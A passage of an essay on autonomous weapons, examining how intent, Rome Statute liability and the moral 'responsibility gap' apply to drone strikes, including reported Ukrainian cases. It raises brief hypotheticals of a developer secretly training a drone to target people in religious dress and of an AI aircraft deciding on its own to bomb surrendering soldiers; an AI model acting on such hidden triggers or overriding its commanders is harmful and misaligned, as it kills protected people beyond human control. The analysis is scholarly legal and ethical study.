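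The 2017 program also cannot represent uncertainty, such as a 0.95 probability of killing a bystander. A companion paper, *Strength Factors* (2017), develops a system of uncertainty for this kind of logic. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, report that researchers have used the same logic for several versions of the doctrine of double effect, and outline an algorithm to help automate the proofs. Choosing double effect over other ethical frameworks is itself a moral decision. *Embedded Ethics* formalises it alongside others and shows that they disagree about what a drone should do in an invented dilemma.

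### Means and side effects in language models

The text that language models learn from includes many discussions of trolley problems, so they might distinguish means from side effects without anyone formalising the difference. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas, specifies a moral hierarchy and tests whether models follow it. They followed it more readily when this meant pulling a lever to switch a trolley than in a transplant case, where it required a more direct act of harm. (In the usual version, a surgeon kills one patient and uses his organs to save several others.)

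The models' answers resemble people's judgements, but this is weak evidence that the models understand the doctrine. *CORDA* suggests that safety training may have taught them to avoid anything that resembles harm. The two cases also differ in more than one way, since the surgeon both uses his victim as a means and harms him directly. A better test would keep the lever in both cases and change only what stops the trolley on the side track, either the man's body or a heavy weight behind him.

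The explanation matters for weapons because a model that has learned to avoid familiar descriptions of harm might refuse to help a surgeon kill a patient, but approve an attack on "track 7" if its input didn't identify track 7 as a person.

### Judging other people's intent

Even a weapon with perfect rules about its own intent would have to judge the intent of the people it encountered. Soldiers must not attack an enemy who is surrendering, and they may attack a civilian only while that civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Applying either rule can require judging what someone is trying to do.

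The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them to help the other side, because he is then taking part in hostilities, but not if he is stealing them for personal gain. A camera might record the same movements in both cases. A soldier who is putting down his rifle to surrender can also look much like one who is about to raise it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

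The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three requirements for direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be designed to support one side against the other. Saito (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argues that the direct causation requirement fails when a civilian launches an autonomous cyberattack. The harm results from choices the software makes after the civilian's involvement ends, so the test treats the launch as indirect participation, even though the civilian intended the harm. A weapon that applied this test correctly would have to spare that person.

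Rules of engagement also often allow soldiers to fire first at someone who shows hostile intent, meaning signs of an imminent attack. A machine has an advantage here because, as Arkin and colleagues point out, it can be programmed to put civilians' lives ahead of its own survival, so it never needs to claim self-defence. If it was unclear whether the man with the pipe was hostile, the drone could have flown closer and risked being shot down. It would have had less time to wait if he had seemed to be threatening soldiers nearby.

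The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons cannot reliably interpret this kind of context, and it wants a treaty banning those that target people. It bases this conclusion on the law and on how target profiles work, not on tests comparing machines with soldiers. The argument is convincing for a weapon that matches sensor readings to a fixed profile, but less so for one that uses a large AI model to interpret video, because the model could take account of much more of the scene.

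To test such a system, researchers could show it and a group of soldiers the same recordings of people surrendering, lying wounded, stealing weapons and preparing to attack. Some would have to be pretending. The researchers would need to report each kind of error separately, because a high overall score could hide a tendency to shoot people who were surrendering.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. Programmers could easily make a drone hold its fire whenever its recognition score was below 0.85, but that score measures only how closely the farmer resembled a man with a rifle. Even if he had been carrying a real rifle, the drone would still have had to determine whether he meant to shoot at soldiers or at crows.

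## Human intent and war crimes committed with autonomous weapons

Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, lets the Court try only human beings, so it cannot try a drone or the company that built it. To convict anyone over the farmer's death, a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular operator, commander, developer or supplier intended and knew. Most of the evidence would date from before the farmer walked into view.

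### Intent in the Rome Statute

The Statute's default mental element is "intent and knowledge", as the British research institute Chatham House explains. Countries may set a lower standard in their own courts, though Chatham House thinks the label "international crime" is too grave for liability without fault. Article 30 of the Statute defines the two words differently for different parts of a crime:

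| Part of the crime | What the person must have in mind | In the farmer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Means to engage in it | The operator meant to switch on the drone |
| Consequence | Means to cause it, or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events | Nobody meant to kill a farmer, so someone must have known that it would happen |
| Circumstance | Is aware that it exists | Someone must have known that there were civilians in the valley |

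The words "will occur" set a high standard, close to the virtual certainty that English judges require. The countries that negotiated the Statute considered a definition of recklessness and left it out. In 2007, early in the Court's first case, judges nevertheless read Article 30 as covering dolus eventualis, a civil-law category for people who foresee a possible result and accept it. Other judges rejected that reading in 2009, and in 2014 the Appeals Chamber adopted virtual certainty as the standard.

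Suppose the operator thinks the drone has a one in five chance of killing a civilian and launches it anyway without good reason. That is recklessness under the Model Penal Code and enough for manslaughter, but it is not intent under Article 30.

### Attacking civilians and causing excessive harm

Article 30 applies unless the Statute provides otherwise, so the wording of each war crime matters too. One crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians taking no direct part in hostilities, and another is intentionally directing an attack against civilian objects, such as homes. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the civilians or the objects to be the target. Neither crime requires a death. In 2014, trial judges in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, held that the equivalent crime in civil wars requires no casualties.

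The commander who sent the drone into the valley intended to attack enemy soldiers. If he believed it would find only soldiers, he did not intend to target a civilian. Article 32 excuses a mistake of fact that rules out the required intent, and it doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable.

The other important crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The civilian harm can be a side effect, so the required mental state is closer to oblique intent. A commander who sent the depot drone knew that it would probably kill the bystander, but few lawyers would call one death clearly excessive for destroying an ammunition depot. If the depot were nearly empty and 50 people were sheltering next door, the prosecutor would have a much stronger case.

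For most crimes, a defendant needs to know only the facts, and the judges decide what those facts amount to. But for excessive harm, a footnote in the Court's Elements of Crimes requires the defendant to have made the value judgement himself, based on the information he had at the time. A commander who lets software weigh lives against military advantage may never make that judgement. Commanders could often be in that position if Sari is right that much of the weighing has to wait until the weapon has found its target.

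### When an error rate becomes knowledge

Knowing a weapon's error rate can amount to knowing that it will kill civilians, if it attacks often enough. The classifier in the previous section flagged about 9 soldiers and 10 farmers in a valley with 10 soldiers and 500 farmers. If the drone attacks flagged people at random, the probability that five strikes kill only soldiers is roughly `(9/19)⁵`, or 2.4 per cent. A commander who had seen this calculation and ordered five strikes would be about 98 per cent sure of killing at least one farmer.

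That looks like awareness of what will happen in the ordinary course of events. But a defence lawyer would say that the commander aimed at soldiers, and being sure of hitting some farmers did not make farmers the target. The prosecutor could reply that he chose to attack everyone the classifier flagged, knowing that most of them were farmers. If that argument failed, the charge would have to be excessive harm, and the judges would decide whether the expected number of dead farmers was clearly excessive compared with the expected number of dead soldiers.

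The commander must also have known the figure. If the developer stated in the manual only that the classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians, the commander might have thought that 2 per cent of the people attacked would be civilians. This is a common mistake about probability, and under Article 32 it could prevent his conviction.

### Galić and recklessness

An earlier court, the Yugoslavia tribunal, took a wider view of intent. The UN Security Council set it up in 1993, and it tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at the people of Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. The tribunal's statute had no equivalent of Article 30, so the judges turned to Additional Protocol I, which makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury.

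In 2003 the trial judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness, where someone is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen, and excludes mere negligence. They also held that the prosecution must show that the attacker knew or should have known that the victims were civilians, although "should have known" seems close to negligence. An indiscriminate attack could count as an attack on civilians.

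On this reading, the operator who accepted a one in five chance of killing a civilian might well be guilty. But Galić's case was very different from a classifier's mistake. His forces had shot at civilians for nearly two years, and the judges convicted him of a campaign whose main purpose was to spread terror, so the conviction depended little on the wider reading. The International Criminal Court also has its own statute and need not follow the tribunal. *Galić* is more useful to a national court whose law uses the Protocol's word.

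Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, examined the mental element of this crime in a 2021 article on autonomous weapons. The people most likely to cause civilian deaths with such a weapon are those who knowingly take a risk with it, so it matters greatly whether recklessness or dolus eventualis is enough to satisfy that element. In *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps*, Bo (2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who had pointed out that criminal law seldom punishes human soldiers' honest mistakes either. Bo replies that humans and machines should not be compared as if they worked separately. Targeting errors usually come in linked series of human and mechanical errors, so accountability has to cover the whole system.

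The farmer's death fits this description. The developer trained the classifier without pictures of pipes, a staff officer wrongly reported that the valley was empty of civilians, and the operator accepted a threshold of 0.85 because it was the default. Each of them knew part of what made the attack dangerous. In *Bank of New England*, an American court could add up what three employees knew and attribute the total to the bank, but a court trying one person cannot attribute to that person what the others knew.

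### The operator, the commander and the developer

An operator who switches on a weapon knowing that its search area contains only a village market clearly intends to attack civilians, just as a gunman who fires into a crowd does. It makes no difference that the software picks the victims. The operator who killed the farmer is much harder to convict. He relied on his orders and on a weapon his army had approved, and he may have known less about its errors than anyone else involved.

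A commander usually knows more than the operator. He may have read the intelligence on the valley, and he chooses the search area, the hours and perhaps the threshold. Under Article 25, ordering a crime is itself an offence, so he could be guilty even if the operator knew nothing. The prosecutor would look for decisions, such as moving the search area from a road to a refugee camp, that make sense only if the commander wanted civilians dead or knew they would die.

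The delay between these decisions and the death does not by itself rule out guilt, because a person who sets a time bomb is guilty even if he is asleep when it goes off. But a bomber knows where his bomb is, whereas a commander who launches a drone at 2 p.m. with orders to search a valley until 5 p.m. knows only what the valley was like when he last had information about it. If farmers come back at 3.30 p.m. and he hears nothing, only his knowledge at launch counts. If someone tells him and he can still recall the drone, the prosecutor can argue that the attack was under way and that he continued it knowing about the farmers. The argument is weaker if he only failed to act, because the Statute has no general rule on omissions.

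A war crime has to be associated with an armed conflict, but a developer may finish the software years before an attack, when the war has not yet started. Several other people then decide whether, where and how to use the software. A developer who merely trained a poor classifier is therefore an unlikely defendant.

A malicious developer might secretly train the drone to attack anyone in a certain kind of religious dress, then deliver it to an army whose commanders suspect nothing. This would be a human version of Ashton's ulterior intent, because the developer has already decided what the drone will do if it encounters someone dressed that way. Article 25 also covers committing a crime through another person, even an innocent one, so the prosecutor could argue that the developer committed the crime through the commander.

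### Command responsibility

Article 28 sets a mental element that is easier to prove against people in charge. A military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A civilian superior must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

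The easier "should have known" test for commanders in Article 28 applies only if their forces committed a crime. A drone cannot commit a crime, and if the operator lacked intent, he did not commit one either. The test therefore does not solve the problem of the farmer, even though a careful commander would have checked the classifier.

Command responsibility is more useful when subordinates misuse the weapon. If operators keep setting drones to search markets for targets and their commander ignores the reports, their intent and his failure to act are together enough to hold him responsible.

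The Court may get a chance to apply these rules to AI. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, and Yoav Gallant, its former defence minister. The warrants allege that both are responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentionally directing attacks against civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the case could lead the Court to examine war crimes involving AI systems, though this depends on many uncertain conditions. The judges would first have to decide whether particular attacks broke the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets.

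### Suppliers as accomplices

Suppliers rarely choose targets, so a prosecutor would normally charge them as accomplices. Article 25(3)(c) covers anyone who assists a crime, including by providing the means, "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Article 25(3)(d) covers a person who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and who either aims to further the group's criminal purpose or knows that the group intends to commit the crime.

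The difference between purpose and knowledge matters because most suppliers act for profit. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to the SS, because it found that he knew the SS was using it to kill people. Under Article 25(3)(c), his lawyers could have argued that his purpose was profit and the killings were only a side effect he foresaw. The prosecutor would probably do better with Article 25(3)(d), under which knowledge of the group's intention is enough.

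*Arms Transfer Complicity Under the Rome Statute* asks whether an arms trader who knowingly fuels atrocities is criminally responsible as well as morally reprehensible. Hassan and Osman argue in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility* that people who facilitate crimes committed with autonomous weapons by providing the means are highly likely to be responsible under Article 25(3)(c). That seems too confident as a general rule, because the provision also requires that they act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and an ordinary sale is poor evidence of that purpose.

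*Contemporary accomplices?*, published on the ICRC's blog in October 2026, takes up the same question for companies that supply AI targeting systems. Since the Court cannot try a company, the defendants would be its managers or engineers. They may be easier to convict than someone who sells rifles, because software suppliers often stay involved after the sale, installing updates, fixing faults and sometimes seeing logs of what the system has done. After signing the contract, an engineer might learn that more than half of the people a classifier flags are farmers, and that commanders are attacking them regardless. If he then sends an update that speeds up the attacks, the prosecutor has a new act of assistance and better evidence of what he knew.

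*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* describes a case of this kind, in which the people involved recognise a system's biases and potential for misuse but justify using it on grounds of national security. The government later uses the system's output to arbitrarily detain members of a group. The people who justified using the system plainly knew of a risk, but it would take further evidence to show that they knew the government intended to commit the crime, or that they wanted to help.

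Company rules can help a manager's defence. A Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) reports that, after a public backlash, OpenAI made clear that customers should not use its systems in autonomous weapons or as a direct aid to lethal targeting. A manager who enforces such a rule can hardly have the purpose of assisting an unlawful strike. But A Contrario ICL points out that companies can revise these commitments, and a manager who drops one at the request of a particular army has shown that he thought about what the army would do.

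### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) that the drone hit a wall on its way to the station and exploded. One of the dead was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had been fleeing. The others were Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

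Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once there, it was to pick its own exact target, most likely the propane tanks its developers had trained it to recognise.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report, lists the evidence that no human was guiding the drone. It was flying in a group of about six drones, which had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The unencrypted data on them included pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that, according to Ukrainian experts, showed which kinds of target the drones had learned to attack.

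This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. It is weaker evidence of who or what chose the target, because a drone could use a camera and terrain pictures only to navigate to fixed coordinates. The code is the main evidence that the drone could choose a target, and the public account of the code comes from Ukraine, a party to the war. Nvidia confirmed that the Times had photographed its modules in the wreckage of two drones, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

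Even if the reports are entirely right, the drone does not seem to have selected its victims in the way that the drone in the valley selected the farmer. It was heading for a petrol station and failed to get round a building. A drone with no ability to recognise anything could have crashed in the same way.

A prosecutor might therefore begin with the station. Russia has not joined the International Criminal Court, but Ukraine has, and the Court can try anyone for war crimes committed on a member's territory. If the station was a civilian object, and the people who programmed the route knew the facts that made it one, they intentionally directed an attack at a civilian object. That crime would be complete even though the drone missed. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended the three deaths, and under the Court's rules the judges could still consider the harm to the victims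 when sentencing.

A petrol station can be a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage, for example because army vehicles refuel there. The reports contain no indication that this station met those conditions. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia was aiming its autonomous drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. Kramer adds that it is unclear why Russia chose these targets. A court would need evidence about this station and about what the Russian planners believed.

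Each person's position would depend on different evidence:

| Person | What the reports suggest | What a prosecutor would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | They programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station | That they knew it was in ordinary civilian use |
| Commander | The tests in the city had been going on since May, in repeated waves | Who chose petrol stations, and what he knew of earlier results |
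| Developers | They trained the software in virtual reality to recognise propane tanks | That they knew the army would use it on civilian sites |
| Resellers | Nvidia's modules reach Russia through third parties | That a particular seller knew of the planned crimes, or wanted to assist them |
| Nvidia's managers | The company says it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot track each device | Far more than a general awareness that some end up in weapons |

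The developers are at greater legal risk than those in the farmer's case, because a classifier for soldiers has an obvious lawful use, whereas one for propane tanks would mostly identify civilian objects. If the instructions they received mentioned petrol stations in Ukrainian cities, the training data would be evidence that they shared the operators' purpose. If they were told only to recognise fuel tanks, they could say that they had army depots in mind.

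Nvidia's managers are at the other extreme. The Jetson Orin is an ordinary robotics product, and Nvidia told the Times that it sells the module to students, developers and startups. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile made in March 2025, after the West imposed sweeping export restrictions. A reseller who ships modules to a drone factory despite those restrictions knows much more about their likely use than Nvidia does, but breaking export rules is not the same as intending a war crime.

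### Did anyone intend the three deaths?

Suppose the prosecutor also wanted to convict someone of attacking or killing the people at the station. If the drone had hit a propane tank while customers were filling their cars, the explosion would very likely have killed some of them. Operators who knew the station was open might have been practically certain that customers would die if the drone worked.

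But it was experimental, and Ukrainian officials say that some of these drones did not even explode. The aircraft bomber's unreliable detonator raises the same problem, and it is no excuse under the Law Commission's 1993 wording. The test in Article 30 is whether a person was aware that the consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and the article does not say whether to assume that the weapon works. If judges did not assume this, operators of a less reliable drone could deny intent more easily, and it would be strange for them to benefit from testing an unfinished weapon over a city.

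Counting the attacks together would help the prosecutor, as in the earlier example of an army that plans 500 strikes. If each drone had a 10 per cent chance of killing a civilian, the chance of at least one death would be 47 per cent for six drones and 96 per cent for 30, so whoever planned the series might have been nearly certain of a death. But the prosecutor would have to persuade the judges that the series was a single attack, or at least that the planner's knowledge about the series counted for each part of it.

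### The reported attack near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a trial two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) says the drones were ten quadcopters. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024, and treats it as unconfirmed.

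The drones flew to the front line and switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which they attacked any target in a set area, with no video and no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Nobody watched the attack, but the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reports that people later flew piloted drones over the area, found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. It is unclear who developed the drones. AVBrief describes them as Kokhanovskyy's own, while the Hungarian site PCWPlus (2026) reports that his present company took no part but that he had first-hand information.

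If the account is true, the people who launched the drones intended to kill whoever was there. They had no particular soldier in mind, but neither does a gunner who shells a trench. Killing enemy soldiers is generally lawful in war, so this was not a criminal intention. In Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, the planners may have had an unlawful target without intending to kill the three people who died.

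If the drones had attacked a farmer, the person who launched them could not have blamed a classifier for mistaking a pipe for a rifle, because he knew that they would attack everyone in the area. His guilt would depend on whether he knew that a civilian was there. If he was sure that everyone had fled, he made a mistake of fact. If he did not check, he was reckless, which was probably enough for the judges in *Galić* but probably not under Article 30.

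Soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender would raise a similar question, since a commander could well foresee that there would be some at a front line. The Statute makes it a crime to kill a soldier who has surrendered, and a separate crime to declare that there will be no survivors. Sending a weapon that attacks everything it sees comes close to that declaration in practice, but the second crime requires a commander to have actually made or ordered the declaration.

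### Castellanos-Jankiewicz and Schmitt

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, thinks these attacks have exposed a gap in the law. He asks who intended the deaths at Zaporizhzhia and answers that the operators selected a target category, not a specific victim. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills unforeseeably and where nobody can observe it.

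Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, had argued the opposite in 2013. He reasoned that a human has to decide how to program an autonomous weapon and whether to use it. Anyone who programs it to do something that amounts to a war crime is responsible for that crime, and so is their commander if the commander knew or should have known and did nothing. Anyone who deploys the weapon is also responsible for taking the precautions that the law requires before an attack.

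Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that this framework depends on individual intent, which is hard to apply once a drone is cut off from its operators. Jamming can make it impossible to verify what the drone detected or attacked, even afterwards. Weapons that adapt during use can do things their designers did not foresee, and in a swarm the decision to kill may come from many machines acting together.

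Zaporizhzhia is a poor example for this argument. According to the reports, the operators selected a particular petrol station as well as a category of target, and if the station was civilian, Schmitt's answer works. The lack of a radio link did not change what they knew when they programmed the route. A missing video would make it harder to prove what the drone attacked, but the prosecutor could use the orders, the route and the target categories in the recovered code to prove what the operators meant it to attack.

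The argument is much stronger in the farmer's case. The commander aimed at a lawful target, used an approved weapon and did not foresee the mistake. Schmitt can say that the commander had a duty to take precautions, and perhaps that he breached it. But the breach makes him a war criminal only if he also had the mental element of a war crime, and carelessness is not enough. Castellanos-Jankiewicz would fill this gap with enforceable duties for states and liability for companies.

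The gap narrows each time the mistake is repeated. After the first farmer dies, the commander may receive a report that the classifier confuses pipes with rifles. If he then sends the drone back to the same valley the next afternoon, with the same software and threshold, he can no longer say the mistake was unforeseeable. But he still knows only that it may happen again, and the prosecutor would need to find out how many farmers were working there and how many attacks he had ordered.

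## Whether anyone is to blame when nobody intended the death

A court might have to acquit everyone involved in the farmer's death, but a person can deserve blame without having committed a war crime. A driver who hits a child while reading a text message did not intend to hurt anyone, but few people would excuse him. Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons will cause deaths for which nobody deserves even this kind of blame. They call such a case a responsibility gap.

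### Machines that learn on the job

The term goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which holds that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through instructions that set out how the machine will behave. If someone burns his house down while using a candle properly, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

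Matthias then imagines a vehicle exploring Mars. It films each stretch of ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command this, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on records it made after landing. In another example, an elevator that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A system that learns by trial and error has to try things that may not work, so its makers cannot eliminate its mistakes without stopping it from learning.

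The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Some machines change their own rules during use, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict everything they will do.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the things these machines do.

Matthias adds that society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.

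The second premise fits a machine that keeps learning after its release. If the drone that killed the farmer stopped learning before launch, its developer could have tested the same software that flew and measured how often it mistook farmers for soldiers. Matthias thinks such statistics don't settle the question of responsibility, because they don't rule out a particular error. But statistics alone are often enough to justify blame. A doctor who treats mild headaches with a drug that kills one patient in a hundred can't excuse himself by saying he couldn't have known which patient would die. Matthias comes close to accepting this in a footnote, where he concedes that an elevator company might be responsible for selling its product without a proper warning.

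### Programmer, commander and machine

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the problem to war. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The bombing is deliberate and involves no mistake. The aircraft's reason may be that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

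Sparrow's argument has five steps:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is not fair to hold the programmers responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon decides to do.
3. It is not fair to hold the commander responsible either.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible.
5. Therefore it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

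Sparrow defends the first step by appealing to respect. He argues that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them and nobody answers for the decision, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, and objects only to weapons that make such deaths typical.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army took on the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, blaming the programmers for its decisions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

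Armies usually hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow thinks this is reasonable as long as a weapon is merely unpredictable. But once a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders only influence what it does, and he risks punishment for decisions he didn't make.

The remaining candidate for blame is the machine, but people could punish it only if they could make it suffer, and the suffering would have to be real enough that they would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that anyone will build such a machine. If somebody did, it would defeat one of the main purposes of military robots, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

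An army could require a person to approve every strike, but Sparrow expects this to be temporary. Battles are becoming too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can attack the radio link. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

In Sparrow's example, the weapon's own intention separates the commander from the deaths. The drone in the farmer example only mistook a pipe for a rifle, so Sparrow's reasoning would allow us to treat its commander like the artillery officer. Sparrow says much the same about all the weapons that existed in 2007. The responsibility gap is therefore widest for machines that come closest to having intentions, and it may not exist for a drone that only matches shapes.

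*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that this picture of the weapon is incoherent. If a machine really makes decisions, it should be responsible for them, and if it doesn't, the decisions belong to people. Sparrow's answer is the child soldier, who decides whom to shoot but is too young to bear full responsibility. This shows that something can fall between a tool and a responsible agent, but it is a poor example of a death with nobody to blame, since most people would put much of the blame on the adult who gave the child a rifle.

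### Blame for taking the risk

The example of the adult with the rifle suggests a reply to Sparrow's claim about commanders, which is that people often deserve blame for giving up control. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park cannot control whom it bites, which is why he should have kept it on a lead. Similarly, a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do knows this and launches it anyway.

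On this view, the commander is to blame for the farmer's death if he was reckless or negligent, even if he did not intend it. The drone's autonomy then counts against him, because the less predictable it is, the worse his decision to use it was.

But the commander can be blamed for recklessness only if sending the drone was a bad decision. Suppose the army has tested the drone thoroughly and found that it wrongly kills one civilian in every 1,000 missions, whereas soldiers on the same missions kill five. Sending the drone may be the most careful choice available. If it then kills the farmer, the commander took a justified risk and was not reckless.

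There is also a question about what the blame is for. Imagine two commanders who launch identical, badly tested drones into two similar valleys. One drone kills a farmer and the other finds nobody. The commanders were equally reckless, so if they deserve blame for the risk, they deserve the same amount. Sparrow could say that the dead farmer's family is still waiting for someone to answer for his death, not for a bad decision that happened to precede it. (Many legal systems punish a careless driver more heavily if somebody dies, which suggests that they share this feeling, though philosophers disagree about whether it is fair.)

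### Officers and their soldiers

Johannes Himmelreich's "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019) challenges the same claim with a different comparison. Commanders are responsible for some of what their soldiers do, although soldiers make their own decisions. An officer who orders a platoon to clear a village does not choose which doors it breaks down or whom it shoots. If he still has enough control to be responsible for what the soldiers do, it is hard to see why he would not be responsible for what a drone does, since a drone is much less autonomous than they are.

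Himmelreich's point is about morality, and the officer's own connection to the death can be the same whether or not somebody else is also guilty. The officer gave the order, and a different order would have led to a different result. Under the Rome Statute, command responsibility roughly adds the officer's blame to that of a guilty subordinate, such as a soldier who murders a prisoner, which is why it did not help with the farmer.

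The comparison is also weaker because soldiers understand more than the words of their orders. If an officer tells them to stop the enemy crossing a valley, he can rely on them to work out that they should leave farmers alone. A drone has only the profile, the threshold and the search area that people gave it. It will never disobey, but it also has no common sense to fill in what its commander forgot. So an officer is careless if he gives a drone the kind of order that would be enough for a platoon.

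Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also treats the chain of command as a system for distributing responsibility. In the farmer's case, this might mean dividing responsibility among the officers who bought the drone, approved its threshold, reported that the valley was empty and ordered the mission. That is more realistic than looking for a single culprit, but each officer may have taken reasonable care, in which case there is no blame to divide.

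### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), reject Sparrow's first step instead. They accept that some killings by autonomous weapons will be nobody's fault, but deny that this makes the weapons wrong to use, since societies already accept such deaths from other technologies. Engineers do not build bridges to withstand every possible storm, and regulators approve medicines that will kill a few patients. Someone is to blame when a product fails more often than it should, but there may be nobody to blame when it meets a reasonable standard and still kills, and people do not usually think this makes the product wrong to use.

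Simpson and Müller judge a weapon mainly by whether it distributes risk fairly, not just by the total number of deaths. Suppose that using drones instead of soldiers would save ten soldiers' lives but kill five more civilians. Total deaths would fall by five, but the army would have protected its own side by shifting danger onto people who should not be targets at all. If the drones also killed fewer civilians, the civilians would have much less to complain about. Simpson and Müller think that some autonomous weapons could pass this kind of test, and that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and make them.

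I think this is the most persuasive of the replies, because it does not depend on finding a culprit.

Its weak point is the comparison with bridges. People who cross a bridge benefit from it and, through their government, have some say in how safe it must be. The farmer had no say in how often a foreign army's drone could kill people like him.

Others doubt that good risk management can replace responsibility. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, says that the responsibility gap remains unresolved after more than a decade of scholarship. Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return, and understands it as a relation between people in which those affected by violence count as humans, not data points. If an army gave the farmer's family an accurate error rate for the drone, Schwarz would not consider that an answer.

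### The wish to punish someone

John Danaher argues in "Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap" (2016) that when something that looks like an agent causes serious harm, people want somebody punished. Robots will cause more and more harm, but they are not suitable targets for punishment, and often their makers and users will not deserve it either. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap. He warns that people may punish a scapegoat or lose faith in a legal system that punishes no one.

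This is a claim about psychology, so it can be true even if Simpson and Müller are right about morality. The most likely scapegoat for the farmer's death is the operator, who knew least about the drone but was the last person to touch it.

Experiments give some idea of whom people would blame. In "AI in the Sky" (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues described a choice between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which would endanger a child, and cancelling the strike, which would risk a terrorist attack. Depending on the version, a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone made the decision. Across three surveys, 72 per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51 per cent about the drone.

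Among respondents who were willing to judge the agent, more than 80 per cent thought that it should launch, whichever kind of agent it was. They blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but the decision made less difference to how much they blamed the machines. Malle and colleagues suggest that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, which could justify a launch. The results on blame exaggerate how willing the public is to blame a drone, because they leave out the many respondents who rejected the idea of judging one.

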